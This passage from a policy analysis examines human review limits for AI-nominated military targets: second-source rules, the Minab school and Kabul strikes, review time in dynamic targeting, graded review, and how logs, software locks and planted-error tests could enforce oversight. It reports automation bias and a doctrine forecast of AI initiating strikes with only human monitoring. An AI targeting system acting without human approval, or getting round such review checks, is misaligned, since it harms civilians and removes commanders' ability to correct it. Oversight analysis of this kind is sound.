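A third source of the same quality, independent of the model and the second source, would reduce the wrongly confirmed targets from 20 to four and raise the valid share to 99.5 percent. It would also leave about 43 more valid targets unconfirmed. If the third report only repeated the second, the file would look just as well supported, but the valid share would stay at 97.7 percent. The confirmation rates are invented, and no military has published real ones. "Valid" means only that the target is what the nomination claims, not that a strike on it would be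 proportionate.

### Standards of certainty and standards of evidence

Military rules already use several terms that sound like corroboration. American rules of engagement commonly require positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target. President Obama's 2013 guidance on counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities was stricter, requiring near certainty both that the intended target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill civilians.

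Both terms describe how sure the commander must be, but neither specifies where the evidence must come from. A commander could be reasonably certain after watching one clear video feed. The Israeli military says its analysts conduct independent examinations, but this does not establish whether they use different data. H.R. 9729 requires a second source but no particular level of certainty.

A force therefore needs both kinds of rule. In the example, a commander who mistook shared data for independent data would believe that 97.7 percent of the confirmed targets were valid when only 91.4 percent were, and could fall short of a certainty standard without knowing it.

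Requiring very high certainty can slow target approval. David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, says planners told him that approving a target in Syria in 2015 could take more than 45 days. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, he blames restrictions that allowed attacks on some targets only with "100 percent certainty of zero collateral damage". A second source would usually be much easier to obtain than complete certainty, especially for a building that a drone can photograph again.

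American practice already included something close to a second-source rule, but it did not prevent the Minab strike. Human Rights Watch (2026) credits US forces with improving their targeting in recent years by relying on multiple intelligence sources and confirming that a target was a lawful military objective before approving a strike. According to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer, officers who find that the Defense Intelligence Agency's targeting data is old should update and verify it with imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

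### The Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, while Amnesty International counted 156 deaths, including 120 children. The navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards used other buildings on the block, which a Just Security legal analysis describes as a lawful target.

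The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, officials have described the inquiry as nearly complete for months, but Pentagon leaders intend to withhold the report until after the November 2026 elections at the earliest. In October, the Pentagon officially said the investigation was continuing. Both chambers' defence bills contain provisions to force the report's release, and the House version would give the Pentagon 30 days after completion to send it to the Armed Services Committee.

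Even that report may have gaps. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that military leaders had held off on ordering the intelligence review that normally helps establish what went wrong.

The reports agree that the information about the site was badly out of date. IBTimes UK's *'Maximum Lethality, Not Tepid Legality'*, drawing on earlier CNN reporting, describes satellite images from 2013 that showed the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Images from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and children's play markings, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. Images from December 2025, two months before the strike, showed dozens of people in the courtyard.

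An American analyst had noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. Nobody had connected that tool to the main database for developing targets, so the note never reached the officers who approved the strike. Zee News also reports that analysts reviewed the building again in later years without correcting the main record.

Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* identifies two databases that carried warnings about old information: the Modernized Integrated Database and MARS, the AI-powered platform that will eventually replace it. A flagged site needed a senior officer's approval before it could join the target list, according to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian account of the CNN report. Three people familiar with the process told CNN that senior commanders approved such targets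 anyway, and two of them said the reason was "expediency".

The commanders did take old data seriously for some targets. Aydogan (2026) reports in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that analysts updated mobile and higher-threat sites first and ran out of time for many fixed ones. That order made sense for protecting American forces from missiles, but it meant that the fixed sites went onto the list with the oldest information, even though most of them would still have been there a week later.

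### Whether AI had a part

The best-supported explanation is that AI contributed because of what people expected it to do. Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators found over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, a summary of Bloomberg's findings, says some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". There is no public evidence that Maven malfunctioned.

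This is a form of automation bias, although the Central Command staff apparently trusted the software to do a check that it didn't do. This account is hard to reconcile with the one in which commanders ignored warnings. Both could be right if the commanders who approved the list saw and overrode the databases' flags about old data, while other staff saw only Maven's display. The unpublished report may explain the discrepancy.

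It is also unclear whether a machine nominated the school as a target. American databases had listed the site as military for years, so a human planner could have selected it without a model's help. According to earlier reports cited by The Decoder, Anthropic's language model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) describes a more limited role, in which Claude helps other software identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Neither account establishes how the school got onto the list.

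### Whether a second source would have caught it

H.R. 9729 might not have prevented the strike even if it had been law in February. If the clause covered the target, an officer could have cited the old database entry as the second source, since people had compiled it and it was not "exclusively generated" by AI. A lawyer could object that an entry can't be a second source for a target that came from it. But a new human report based on the entry would have met the wording more easily and been just as wrong.

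The table compares what different sources could have contributed. The answers about the bill are interpretations, since no court or agency has applied it.

| Possible second source | Acceptable under H.R. 9729? | Different data from the old entry? | Likely to reveal the school? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old database entry | Arguably | No | No |
| A new human report based on that entry | Probably | No | No |
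| A satellite image from 2013 | Probably | Possibly | No |
| The analyst's note from 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A satellite image from December 2025 | Probably | Yes | Yes |

A requirement for different data would therefore have helped only if the data also had to be recent. For a fixed site, the rule could require that someone has observed the building within the past 90 days, for example, though a military could choose a longer period for a remote radar station than for a building in a town. A recent image would very probably have led an attentive analyst to question this target, given what the 2018 and 2025 images showed.

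An officer who has to find only one confirming source can stop at the first that agrees, and in Minab the old entry would have been easier to find than the 2019 note. A better rule would require a search for evidence against the target and hold the approval until someone had resolved any conflict. Civilian-harm specialists are an obvious choice for this work, but Aydogan reports that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and Straight Arrow News says officials later restored only a handful.

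Even a well-drafted rule might have failed, since commanders had overridden the warnings they already had. The main advantage of a statute is that an officer could not set it aside merely because the campaign was rushed, and H.R. 9729 would provide this because it has no waiver. Under a strict version, Central Command would have had to photograph the fixed sites again, leave the unverified ones off the first day's list or start the war later. Leaving the Minab site off would probably have made little military difference, since the analysts had placed such targets in a lower tier.

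### When AI has processed the second source too

A strict ban on AI in the second source would be very hard to follow. Maven combines data from many sources, and software now sorts, translates or labels much of what analysts read. If reviewers couldn't corroborate a target with any data that had passed through the platform, they might have almost nothing left except a phone call to someone near the target. The sponsors may have chosen the words "not exclusively generated" for this reason, although they haven't said so.

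Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a Palantir tool that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. The tool always checks the No Strike List, a global register of protected civilian sites, and the user chooses the other data, the search radius and the number of checks. Because the list can be out of date, Palantir suggests adding phone locations, social media posts and reports from aid workers. A second Palantir application uses AI to search such material for signs of civilians, and a targeting officer accepts or rejects its findings.

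Many of these sources are independent of a military database even though AI has processed them. A parent's photograph of a school sports day is better evidence about Minab than a human analyst's repeated readings of the 2013 entry. Whether the data comes from a separate observation matters more than whether an algorithm handled it. A rule could allow software to find the photograph, as long as a person looked at the original and not only at the software's description.

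The two sources can still share an error. If the program that nominated the warehouse also selects the confirming evidence, it may return only images that resemble the ones it has already misread. Two models trained on similar pictures may both mistake the same lorry for a missile carrier. A second model could be a useful check, but a military should measure how often the two models make the same mistakes before treating their agreement as confirmation.

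The test also has to apply to each nomination separately. If Maven nominated the warehouse from satellite images alone, an intercepted message held elsewhere in Maven would still be independent evidence. To know that, the reviewer needs a list of the data behind the nomination. The Senate committee's version of the annual defence bill would require systems to keep such records. The records would be more useful for corroboration if reviewers could see them before approval instead of only during an investigation.

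Deptula doubts that civilian-protection tools of this kind would be useful in a war with China, where he expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. He argues that senior commanders there would be in deeply buried bunkers, far from civilians. He may be right about the bunkers, but the people who listed the Minab site also thought they knew what was there. A planner can safely exempt a target from such checks only if the information about it is current.

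After the strike, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag reasons to disqualify it, according to the Hindustan Times. This use of software is promising because it can search thousands of old files for contradictions much faster than an analyst can. The tools would have caught the error in Minab only if someone had connected them to the system that held the 2019 note or given them a newer picture.

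## Whether the limits can hold in dynamic targeting

The Minab school would still have been there a week later, so checking it again would have had few drawbacks. Many other targets move, and some are about to fire. Armed forces attack these through dynamic targeting, and a common objection to review limits is that this leaves no time for them. The objection holds for some targets, depending on which step is delayed and what the target could do in the meantime.

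### Where the minutes go

The US military divides the kill chain for dynamic targets into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College, describes how software could speed up this sequence but gives no times for the steps. A typical time would mean little, because one missile launcher may stay in place for three minutes and another for three days. The table uses an invented case in which a launcher parks in a clearing and will drive off after 20 minutes.

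| Step | What happens | Time in the example | Cost of a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Software flags the launcher in an image | 1 minute | Uses up time before anyone knows about the launcher |
| Fix | An analyst confirms what it is and where | 2 minutes | Can lose the launcher if no sensor is following it |
| Track | A drone keeps it in view | Alongside the other steps | Low while the drone stays, but a gap may mean starting again |
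| Target | Staff choose a weapon and estimate the harm, and a commander approves | 5 minutes | Low until the spare time runs out |
| Engage | The weapon reaches the launcher | 7 minutes | Often loses the target |
| Assess | Analysts examine the result | Afterwards | Low, unless the launcher survived |

The steps take 15 minutes, which leaves five to spare. That is enough for an extra two minutes of review, but an extra ten would lose the launcher. The staff could gain time by sending an aircraft towards the clearing before the commander decides. If three of the seven minutes in the engage step are spent flying there, sending the aircraft early raises the spare time from five minutes to eight.

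A review can take longer while a drone is tracking a mobile launcher, because the reviewer may still be able to order a strike after the launcher drives away. But if the launcher then stops in a village, the staff would have to estimate the harm to civilians again.

Lowrance and colleagues are especially concerned about queues. They imagine satellites scanning the area around an enemy base and software that could produce thousands of possible targets in seconds. Suppose it flags 1,000 launchers like this one at once, and each of ten analysts takes two minutes to fix one. The analysts could start on only 30 before the five spare minutes ran out. Cutting the check to one minute would raise that to 70. Shorter checks alone would therefore let the analysts reach few more targets. The command would do better to put the most dangerous launchers first, add analysts or, as Lowrance and colleagues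 propose, let some detections skip this check.

They also expect a major war to push more targets into dynamic targeting. Planners prepare deliberate attacks 24 to 96 hours ahead, and many enemy vehicles will have moved by then. A law that exempted all dynamic targeting could therefore exempt much of the war's targeting.

### How urgent targets differ

Defence against incoming missiles leaves the least time for review. The defenders may have a fraction of a second or several minutes, and reviewing each missile as carefully as a warehouse would be pointless. The useful human decisions come earlier, when someone sets limits of the kind that Wesley and Poynton propose. ARI's five-second proposal excludes such defences for the same reason.

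Staff usually have time for some checking when the target is a mobile launcher. If a drone is already overhead, a second analyst can examine its video while the staff choose a weapon. The commander still has to weigh the risk that the launcher will fire during the check, which is much higher if the crew are raising a missile than if they are asleep.

Troops under fire may have only seconds, but they often have direct evidence of who is shooting at them. If software proposes a building as the source of the fire, a radio call to the troops could quickly corroborate this independently of the model, though the troops may not know who else is in the building.

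Commanders often have much more time when the target is a person under long surveillance. According to Lowrance and colleagues, individual targets in recent counterinsurgency wars might take weeks or months to develop. The opportunity to strike can still close suddenly. An article in War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical enemy commander who is about to leave a compound for an unknown destination. Letting him go could lead to deaths later, but the threat is less immediate than that of a missile already in flight.

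### The arguments over speed

The military case against delay is serious because a launcher that survives for another ten minutes may fire on an airfield or a column of troops. Lowrance and colleagues expect thousands of targets a day in a large war, many of them weapons that directly threaten the force, and argue that an army must strike them faster than the enemy can strike back.

The enemy may also not accept such limits. Lyngaas notes in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that some potential adversaries of the United States care much less about avoiding civilian casualties. If two artillery forces are hunting each other and one has to wait two minutes longer before each shot, it will probably lose more guns.

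Faster software can also help the reviewer. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems, work that Maven now does in one. CSIS argues that such savings leave more time for judgment, and this argument is particularly strong for dynamic targets. If software saves four minutes on the launcher's file, the reviewer could spend them looking for people nearby without delaying the strike.

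Commanders can also use those minutes to attack other targets. Michael Kurilla, the retired general who oversaw the 2025 bombing of Iran, has said that the ability to gather and analyse data once limited the pace of operations in Afghanistan. Central Command later built a system to "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours", with room for more. He presented this as an achievement, and it is good evidence that much of the gain went into striking more targets. It does not show that reviews became shorter, because Lyngaas also reports that the extra data created a need for more people to review and approve targets.

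According to the article in War on the Rocks, 1,000 strikes in a day leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That figure assumes one person makes every decision in turn. Ten officers working in parallel around the clock would have more than 14 minutes per target.

The argument about ruthless opponents applies best to targets that can shoot back or escape. It gives little reason to rush the review of an old entry for a building. The War on the Rocks article accepts that Western forces need to match their opponents' capabilities, but argues that restraint holds alliances together and sustains public support for a war. That is plausible over several years, but it does little to help a gun crew under fire now.

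The same author thinks software could improve oversight without slowing it, for example by generating arguments against each proposed strike as a "live red team". This is promising for catching errors that show up in the available data. But the author concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning may take up the time the machine saved, and that software may already have determined which options a commander sees.

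Sometimes the best answer is to hold fire and keep watching, which soldiers call tactical patience. General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, told a briefing that American forces would normally have time to watch a target in Afghanistan from several aircraft and learn its "pattern of life", the routine of the people there (U.S. Central Command, 2021). He was explaining why a strike in Kabul three weeks earlier had been different.

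### The Kabul strike

On 26 August 2021, a bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians at Kabul airport during the American evacuation. Another attack seemed imminent. In the 36 hours before the Americans launched a drone strike, commanders at the airport and the team running the drones received more than 60 intelligence reports about threats, some contradictory. A white Toyota Corolla was one of the most frequent details.

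The team, known as a strike cell, was based in Qatar, according to Janes. At 8:52 a.m. on 29 August, the team used drones to watch a white Corolla arrive at a compound that it associated with ISIS-K, and then followed the car for eight hours. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group. Khan (2023) recounts in *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* that Ahmadi spent the day collecting his employer's laptop, driving colleagues and loading water canisters to take home. Analysts thought that a carefully handled package contained explosives and that his "erratic route" was an attempt to avoid surveillance.

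At 4:51 in the afternoon, Ahmadi pulled into a walled courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. A missile hit the car at 4:53, killing ten civilians, including seven children. People, not software, chose this target, but the case is still a good test of the limits because the cell had plenty of time to watch the car but only about two minutes to examine the courtyard where it stopped.

McKenzie called it "not a rushed strike" but said the cell lacked "the luxury of time" to establish a pattern of life. The cell fired when it did because the car had stopped, which the cell thought would reduce the danger to civilians, and because the car could have reached the airport very quickly. But one person told investigators that new intelligence had indicated the attack would not come until the next day. According to Khan, military staff still worried about losing the car. If the person who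 spoke to investigators was right, the case for firing within two minutes was much weaker than McKenzie's briefing suggested.

A minimum review time counted from when the cell first suspected the car would have made no difference, since the eight hours that followed would satisfy any plausible rule. A minimum counted from the car's last stop might have helped. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that a child was visible in video from two minutes before the launch, but that nobody noticed at the time. Khan adds that a CIA drone observed children, possibly in the car, moments before the impact. Ten more minutes would have given the cell a reasonable chance to see a child or hear from the CIA.

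But the cell would still have believed that the car carried a bomb, and a commander might have decided to strike anyway to prevent a larger attack. Waiting ten minutes would also have been risky if the belief had been correct. One compromise would have been to approve a strike only if the car left towards the airport. That would have protected the airport while analysts studied the courtyard, though hitting a moving car in the street could have killed other people.

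A workload cap would almost certainly have had no effect. The cell was following several vehicles, but McKenzie said it watched no other as closely as this one. A single nomination is well below any sensible daily limit. The pressure came from the stream of threat reports, which a cap on nominations would not cover.

Independent corroboration had the best chance of preventing the strike, although the cell thought it already had some. Intelligence reports described a white Corolla, and the drones found one. These were different kinds of evidence, but the description could have fit many cars. General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who led a second review, told reporters that the intelligence itself had probably not failed. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he thought the error was in linking it to a specific house and car. The day after the strike, attackers did fire rockets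 at the airport, from a vehicle that New York Times journalists identified as a white Toyota.

The drone video would have satisfied H.R. 9729's second-source clause. A stricter rule would have required evidence about this particular car or driver, and a search for evidence that the target had been misidentified. The Corolla spent about three and a half hours that day at a compound that contained an office of Ahmadi's employer, Nutrition and Education International. McKenzie said the military "now" knew this, which suggests the cell did not know it then. Checking the address could have raised doubts long before the car reached the courtyard.

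Said's main recommendations were similar. He wanted a procedure to counter confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief), better communication and a better assessment of whether civilians were present. The crews operating the drones could add context only through a chat system. Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* describes his proposal to put someone in the strike cell whose job is to question its conclusions. That person could ask in a few seconds what innocent activity would look the same from above, though finding the answer may take much longer.

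Said limited these recommendations to urgent defensive strikes in cities and warned against applying the case to the whole drone programme. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disagreed, arguing that his own account raised doubts about the programme's basic methods. Even on Said's narrow reading, the case weakens any broad exemption for self-defence, because he recommended additional checks for the strikes that lawmakers are likely to exempt first from review limits.

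### Review that varies with the risk

The same minimum review can't sensibly apply to both an incoming rocket and a parked car. The main alternative is graded review, in which reviewers would check more when civilians may be present, a mistake would be irreversible or the model's output is uncertain. A launcher in open desert might need only confirmation from a second sensor, while the same launcher beside an apartment block would also need a second reviewer and an estimate of who was inside. Two of the bills and proposals described here contain parts of such a scale, but none contains a full one.

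Lowrance and colleagues propose software that determines how much human checking each target needs. It uses two scores from 0 to 100: the AI's confidence in its detection and the commander's risk tolerance, which is set with a dial. The software uses fuzzy logic, which lets a score belong partly to two categories. In their example, a risk tolerance of 33 is half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 is half moderate and half high.

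This gives four combinations, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Designers assign each combination a value of 0 for minimum human involvement, 0.5 for moderate or 1 for maximum. Suppose they choose 0 for high confidence with moderate tolerance, 1 for moderate confidence with low tolerance, and 0.5 for the other two:

0.25 × (0 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5

A result below 0.25 means minimum human involvement and one above 0.75 means maximum, so this target gets moderate involvement. At the maximum, a person must verify the output of every step. At the moderate level, a person steps in only if the AI's confidence or its estimate of the risk to civilians and friendly forces fails a strict threshold. At the minimum, software performs every step except the last, in which an officer decides whether to strike.

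An officer makes the final decision at every level of review, but that decision is a weaker check at the minimum level, where nobody else has checked the file. A busy officer may approve it, assuming that the software would have sent a doubtful case to an analyst.

The confidence score is also a poor guide to some errors. Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier trained on exposed vehicles in summer may misidentify partly hidden ones in winter. The score will not necessarily be lower for those misidentifications.

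The dial does not separate risks to troops from risks to civilians. A commander whose troops are about to be overrun has good reason to accept more risk near them. But if the same setting applies across the command's area, it also reduces the checks on an apartment block far from the fighting. Lowrance and colleagues mention collateral damage as a possible additional input to the controller. It would be better still to require a minimum level of checking wherever civilians are likely to be present, which neither the dial nor a high confidence score could reduce. Their design is untested, and they leave experiments to future work.

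Senator Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, leaves more to the Pentagon. It covers AI that recommends targets for lethal operations and would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to extra human review, but it doesn't define those outputs or set a time for the review. It also doesn't require a strike to wait for the result, so an officer could refer a doubtful nomination to a colleague and approve it before the colleague replied. A stronger version would block approval until the second reviewer had answered, unless an exception applied.

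The bill offers a useful model for that exception in a separate section, which bans most autonomous weapons. That section would still allow supervised systems to intercept sudden or massed attacks on installations and vehicles with people in them. These systems could defend only a specific area or asset, for a specific period, and could attack military objects but not people. A similar exception to graded review would cover a ship shooting down a missile but not a drone team following a man around Kabul.

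Troops under fire would need another exception, which should end when the threat does. A workable test would be whether the commander reasonably expects the attack to land before the review can finish. This would be harder to abuse than a general exemption for "self-defence", which commanders might apply too freely. Under this test, the new intelligence in Kabul would have ruled out the exception, because an attack expected the next day would have left time for review.

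Some checks take no time during a strike. The Gillibrand bill would require realistic testing and written approval from a very senior official before the military used such software in operations. Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that doctrine should fix in advance the points at which a human must intervene, so that officers don't have to argue for a check in the middle of a battle. But Crifasi also lists time as the most compelling measure of AI's performance in targeting. If commanders judged the system mainly by speed, every required intervention would look like a failure, including one that stopped a mistaken strike.

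### The April 2026 doctrine

The Pentagon's current doctrine anticipates less human involvement. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revised edition of its joint targeting manual without announcing it. The new edition is unclassified but not public, so the best account is *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, by Bloomberg reporters who reviewed the changes. The Pentagon also revised the manual in 2024, but the latest public edition is from 2018.

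According to Bloomberg, a new chapter of the manual on the future of targeting anticipates a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems. The chapter is a forecast and does not authorize removing human approval today. The manual also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight, and an appendix cautions that automation does not replace human thinking.

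The change would still undermine limits designed for today's process, in which a slow reviewer delays a strike because a person has to approve it. If software initiated strikes and a person only monitored them, a strike would go ahead before a slow reviewer could stop it. Like ARI's window, a minimum review time would then protect civilians only if the software had to wait for approval. A workload cap would need a similar rule, because otherwise further strikes would proceed unmonitored once the monitor reached the limit.

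The manual also suggests that AI could compare data from several platforms "to corroborate veracity of collected information". The comparison would provide independent corroboration only if the platforms had made separate observations. If Congress passed H.R. 9729 or a fixed review limit, the Pentagon would have to revise the manual to comply, since doctrine can't override a statute. Without a statute, the Pentagon could change the human role again in the next edition, and the public might again learn of the change only from a reporter.

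## Measuring and enforcing the limits

An armed force can enforce limits on the review of machine-nominated targets only if it knows which targets software nominated. The Pentagon may not reliably know this. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had played a part in strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024. Hehir campaigns for rules on military AI, and her account is second-hand. But Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA also told a congressional commission in September 2026 that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to the improper targeting of civilians, Military Times reported.

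The software could solve most of this problem by marking each file it creates as machine-nominated, with a label that nobody could remove. The label would still miss some targets. For example, an analyst might ask a language model for military sites near a road and type one of the answers into a new file, which would then look like human work. The rule would have to require analysts to declare this, and auditors could compare new files with the questions analysts had put to the model.

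### What to record

| Limit | What to record | What an investigator still could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum review time | When the reviewer opened and closed the file, and which documents were on the screen | Whether the reviewer read them |
| Workload cap | Every decision, with its time and the reviewer's name | Whether the reviewer was too tired to think, or had lent a colleague the login |
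| Independent corroboration | The original observation behind each source, who or what made it, and when | Whether both sources contain the same mistake |

A record that a reviewer opened a file doesn't show that they read it. Software could also log which pages they scrolled through and which images they enlarged, but a bored reviewer can scroll without reading. A short written answer would be better evidence. If reviewers had to give the strongest reason to doubt that a nominated warehouse was military, an auditor could compare their answers with the file. These answers would lose their value if reviewers pasted in the same sentence every time or had a language model write them.

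Recording who decided is also hard because several people approve different steps. Senator Schiff's U.S. Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would require records of target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions in enough detail for a later review of compliance. It would also make a "designated commander" accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, defined as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the system. That officer might be several levels above the reviewer and never have opened the file. The log should therefore name everyone who approved a step, as well as the person responsible for the result.

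Schiff's record-keeping requirement would not apply to software whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets, or to systems that are not weapons. The Pentagon could argue that the requirement therefore doesn't cover Maven. Senator Gillibrand's bill, which does cover target-recommendation software, would require logs good enough for oversight and investigations, but it doesn't specify whether the logs must include the reviewer's actions.

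An auditor can check a reviewer's time and number of decisions without understanding the model, and can check corroboration with only a list of the data the model used. The three limits therefore need not be held up because some experts doubt that anyone can properly audit these systems. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing that small changes in a statistical system's inputs can produce very different outputs, and that investigators may struggle to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation. This is a serious problem for anyone asking why the software nominated the warehouse.

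The software should create these records automatically, because people's reports of their own compliance are often poor. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found an example in its evaluation of the Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm. Commands had entered their own progress in a tracking tool, and a Pentagon policy official called the data incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff replied that it had required supporting documents, but the evaluators couldn't access the tool to confirm this. A targeting cell that entered its own review times would probably produce data with the same problems.

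### Who could enforce the limits

A software lock could prevent violations, whereas auditors and courts usually discover them afterwards. It could disable the approve button until the minimum time had passed, withhold a thirteenth file from a reviewer capped at twelve, or require a reference to a second source. It couldn't determine whether that source was independent, and it wouldn't stop a strike that an officer ordered by radio.

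An office outside the operational chain of command should control the lock on minimum review times. Commanders already choose most of what Palantir's civilian-protection tool searches, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. If they could change a minimum review time as easily, they would be most likely to shorten it when they were in a hurry.

Internal auditors can read classified files within days and know what a good review looks like, but they often answer to the commander whose unit they are auditing. An inspector general is more independent and can also see classified material. In May 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General announced an evaluation of the targeting cycle at US Southern Command, so it evidently considers targeting part of its job. But its evaluations are slow, and the one on civilian harm ran from late 2024 to May 2026.

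An inspector can also approve a procedure that works badly. In May 2021, the same office concluded that Central Command had followed its procedures for strikes and casualty reporting. That December, the New York Times published a scathing review of 1,300 of the command's civilian casualty reports, and a RAND study soon corroborated it (Waldman and Paradis, *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making*, 2022). An auditor who checked only that reviewers spent two minutes on each file could make the same mistake.

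Congress can change the law, withhold money and demand documents, but it depends on the Pentagon for much of its information. On 12 March 2026, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the Minab school as a target. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, which might answer that question.

Courts would probably play the smallest part in enforcing the limits. American judges have generally declined to review military strikes, and any case would come long afterward. But a court can order others to investigate. Waldman and Paradis cite an Israeli Supreme Court ruling on targeted killing, which is usually dated to December 2006, though they give 2005. The court allowed such strikes only if a thorough, independent investigation followed, covering the identification of the target and the circumstances of the attack.

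These rules won't deter anyone if breaking them has no consequences. In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, the anthropologist Roberto González asked what penalties military personnel would face for violating the proposed laws, and whether they would amount to more than a reprimand. A military service could issue a review limit as a general order, since disobeying one is already an offence under American military law. But it would be unfair to punish a reviewer whose commander had set a pace that made compliance impossible. Schiff's bill would require procedures for personnel to report concerns about AI anonymously, which could expose commanders who set such a pace.

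A government could do little to verify a rival's reviews. Satellite images can show damaged buildings but not how long an officer spent on a file. Review logs would reveal intelligence sources, so a government would be very reluctant to share them, and the other side wouldn't know whether they were complete. A state could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, which would let a later investigator detect changes but not entries that were false from the start. A treaty on review times would therefore depend mostly on trust, and a state that suspected its rival of cheating would be tempted to shorten its own reviews.

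### Waivers and notification duties

The 2026 Senate bills contain no review limits, but anyone drafting one would probably copy the bills' waivers and exceptions.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, another U.S. Senate bill, would prohibit autonomous weapons from using lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The Secretary of Defense could waive the prohibition for a particular system for up to a year, and the text sets no limit on the number of renewals. The Secretary could not delegate the decision, and would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances required the waiver and that the system met a standard for errors. Congress would receive notice within five days, though the Secretary could put part of the notice in a classified annex.

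The United States struck 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, so a similar waiver of a review limit could have covered all of them before Congress heard about it five days later.

Gillibrand's bill would require the Pentagon to notify Congress 15 days before it first used a category of high-consequence AI, such as target-recommendation software, in operations. In extraordinary circumstances, it could give notice up to 48 hours after the first use. This timetable is stricter than Slotkin's, but it applies only to the first deployment in each category. The Pentagon might not have to notify Congress again if it later increased the number of targets tenfold. Slotkin's bill handles this better, because it would require a new notice for a substantial change to a waived system's algorithms, missions or targets.

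Critics disagree about how much these exceptions matter. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Responsible Statecraft that they are very strict and would require a credible explanation from senior officials, though he conceded that a determined Pentagon "will always find a way to get around Congress". González objected that an undersecretary who has promoted military AI could approve high-consequence uses under Gillibrand's bill. He also thought leaving "appropriate" undefined would probably make Slotkin's bill meaningless. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict preferred requiring a congressional vote before the military could use a system that might kill civilians with little human intervention. Gillibrand's bill already takes this approach to fully autonomous weapons.

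Congress can't vote on each strike against a mobile launcher, but it could vote before the Pentagon suspended a review limit for an entire campaign. Commanders could keep the power to issue shorter waivers if each applied only to a named class of target and expired within hours. A twelve-hour waiver for launchers, for example, would leave the limit in force for warehouses. A one-year waiver for a whole region would effectively abolish the limit there. The notice to Congress should include the number of strikes made under the waiver, so that Congress could see whether it was used for a few emergencies or for thousands of strikes.

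### Testing whether reviewers catch errors

Reviewers can comply fully with a limit and still miss mistakes. Their rejection rate gives a first indication of whether they are finding them. If about one nomination in ten is wrong, as Abraham's sources believed of Lavender, a reviewer who approves 300 in a row has almost certainly approved some errors. But a reviewer who rejects 30 of the 300 isn't necessarily any better, because those 30 may not be the mistaken ones.

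Second readings reveal more. Suppose two reviewers read the same 200 nominations without seeing each other's decisions. The first finds 12 errors and the second finds 15, and nine errors are on both lists. The second reviewer has therefore caught nine of the first reviewer's 12, or 75 percent. If that rate holds for all the errors, the 15 that the second reviewer found are 75 percent of the total:

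estimated errors = (12 × 15) / 9 = 20

Together the two reviewers found 18 different errors, so about two remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. It assumes that every reported error is real and that one reviewer's misses don't predict the other's. If bad data misled both reviewers, the estimate would be too low.

Planted errors avoid that problem because the testers already know the answer. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software inserts an image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real bag and then notifies the screener that it was a test. Managers learn how often each screener spots the inserted images, and screeners have a reason to stay alert because any X-ray might include one.

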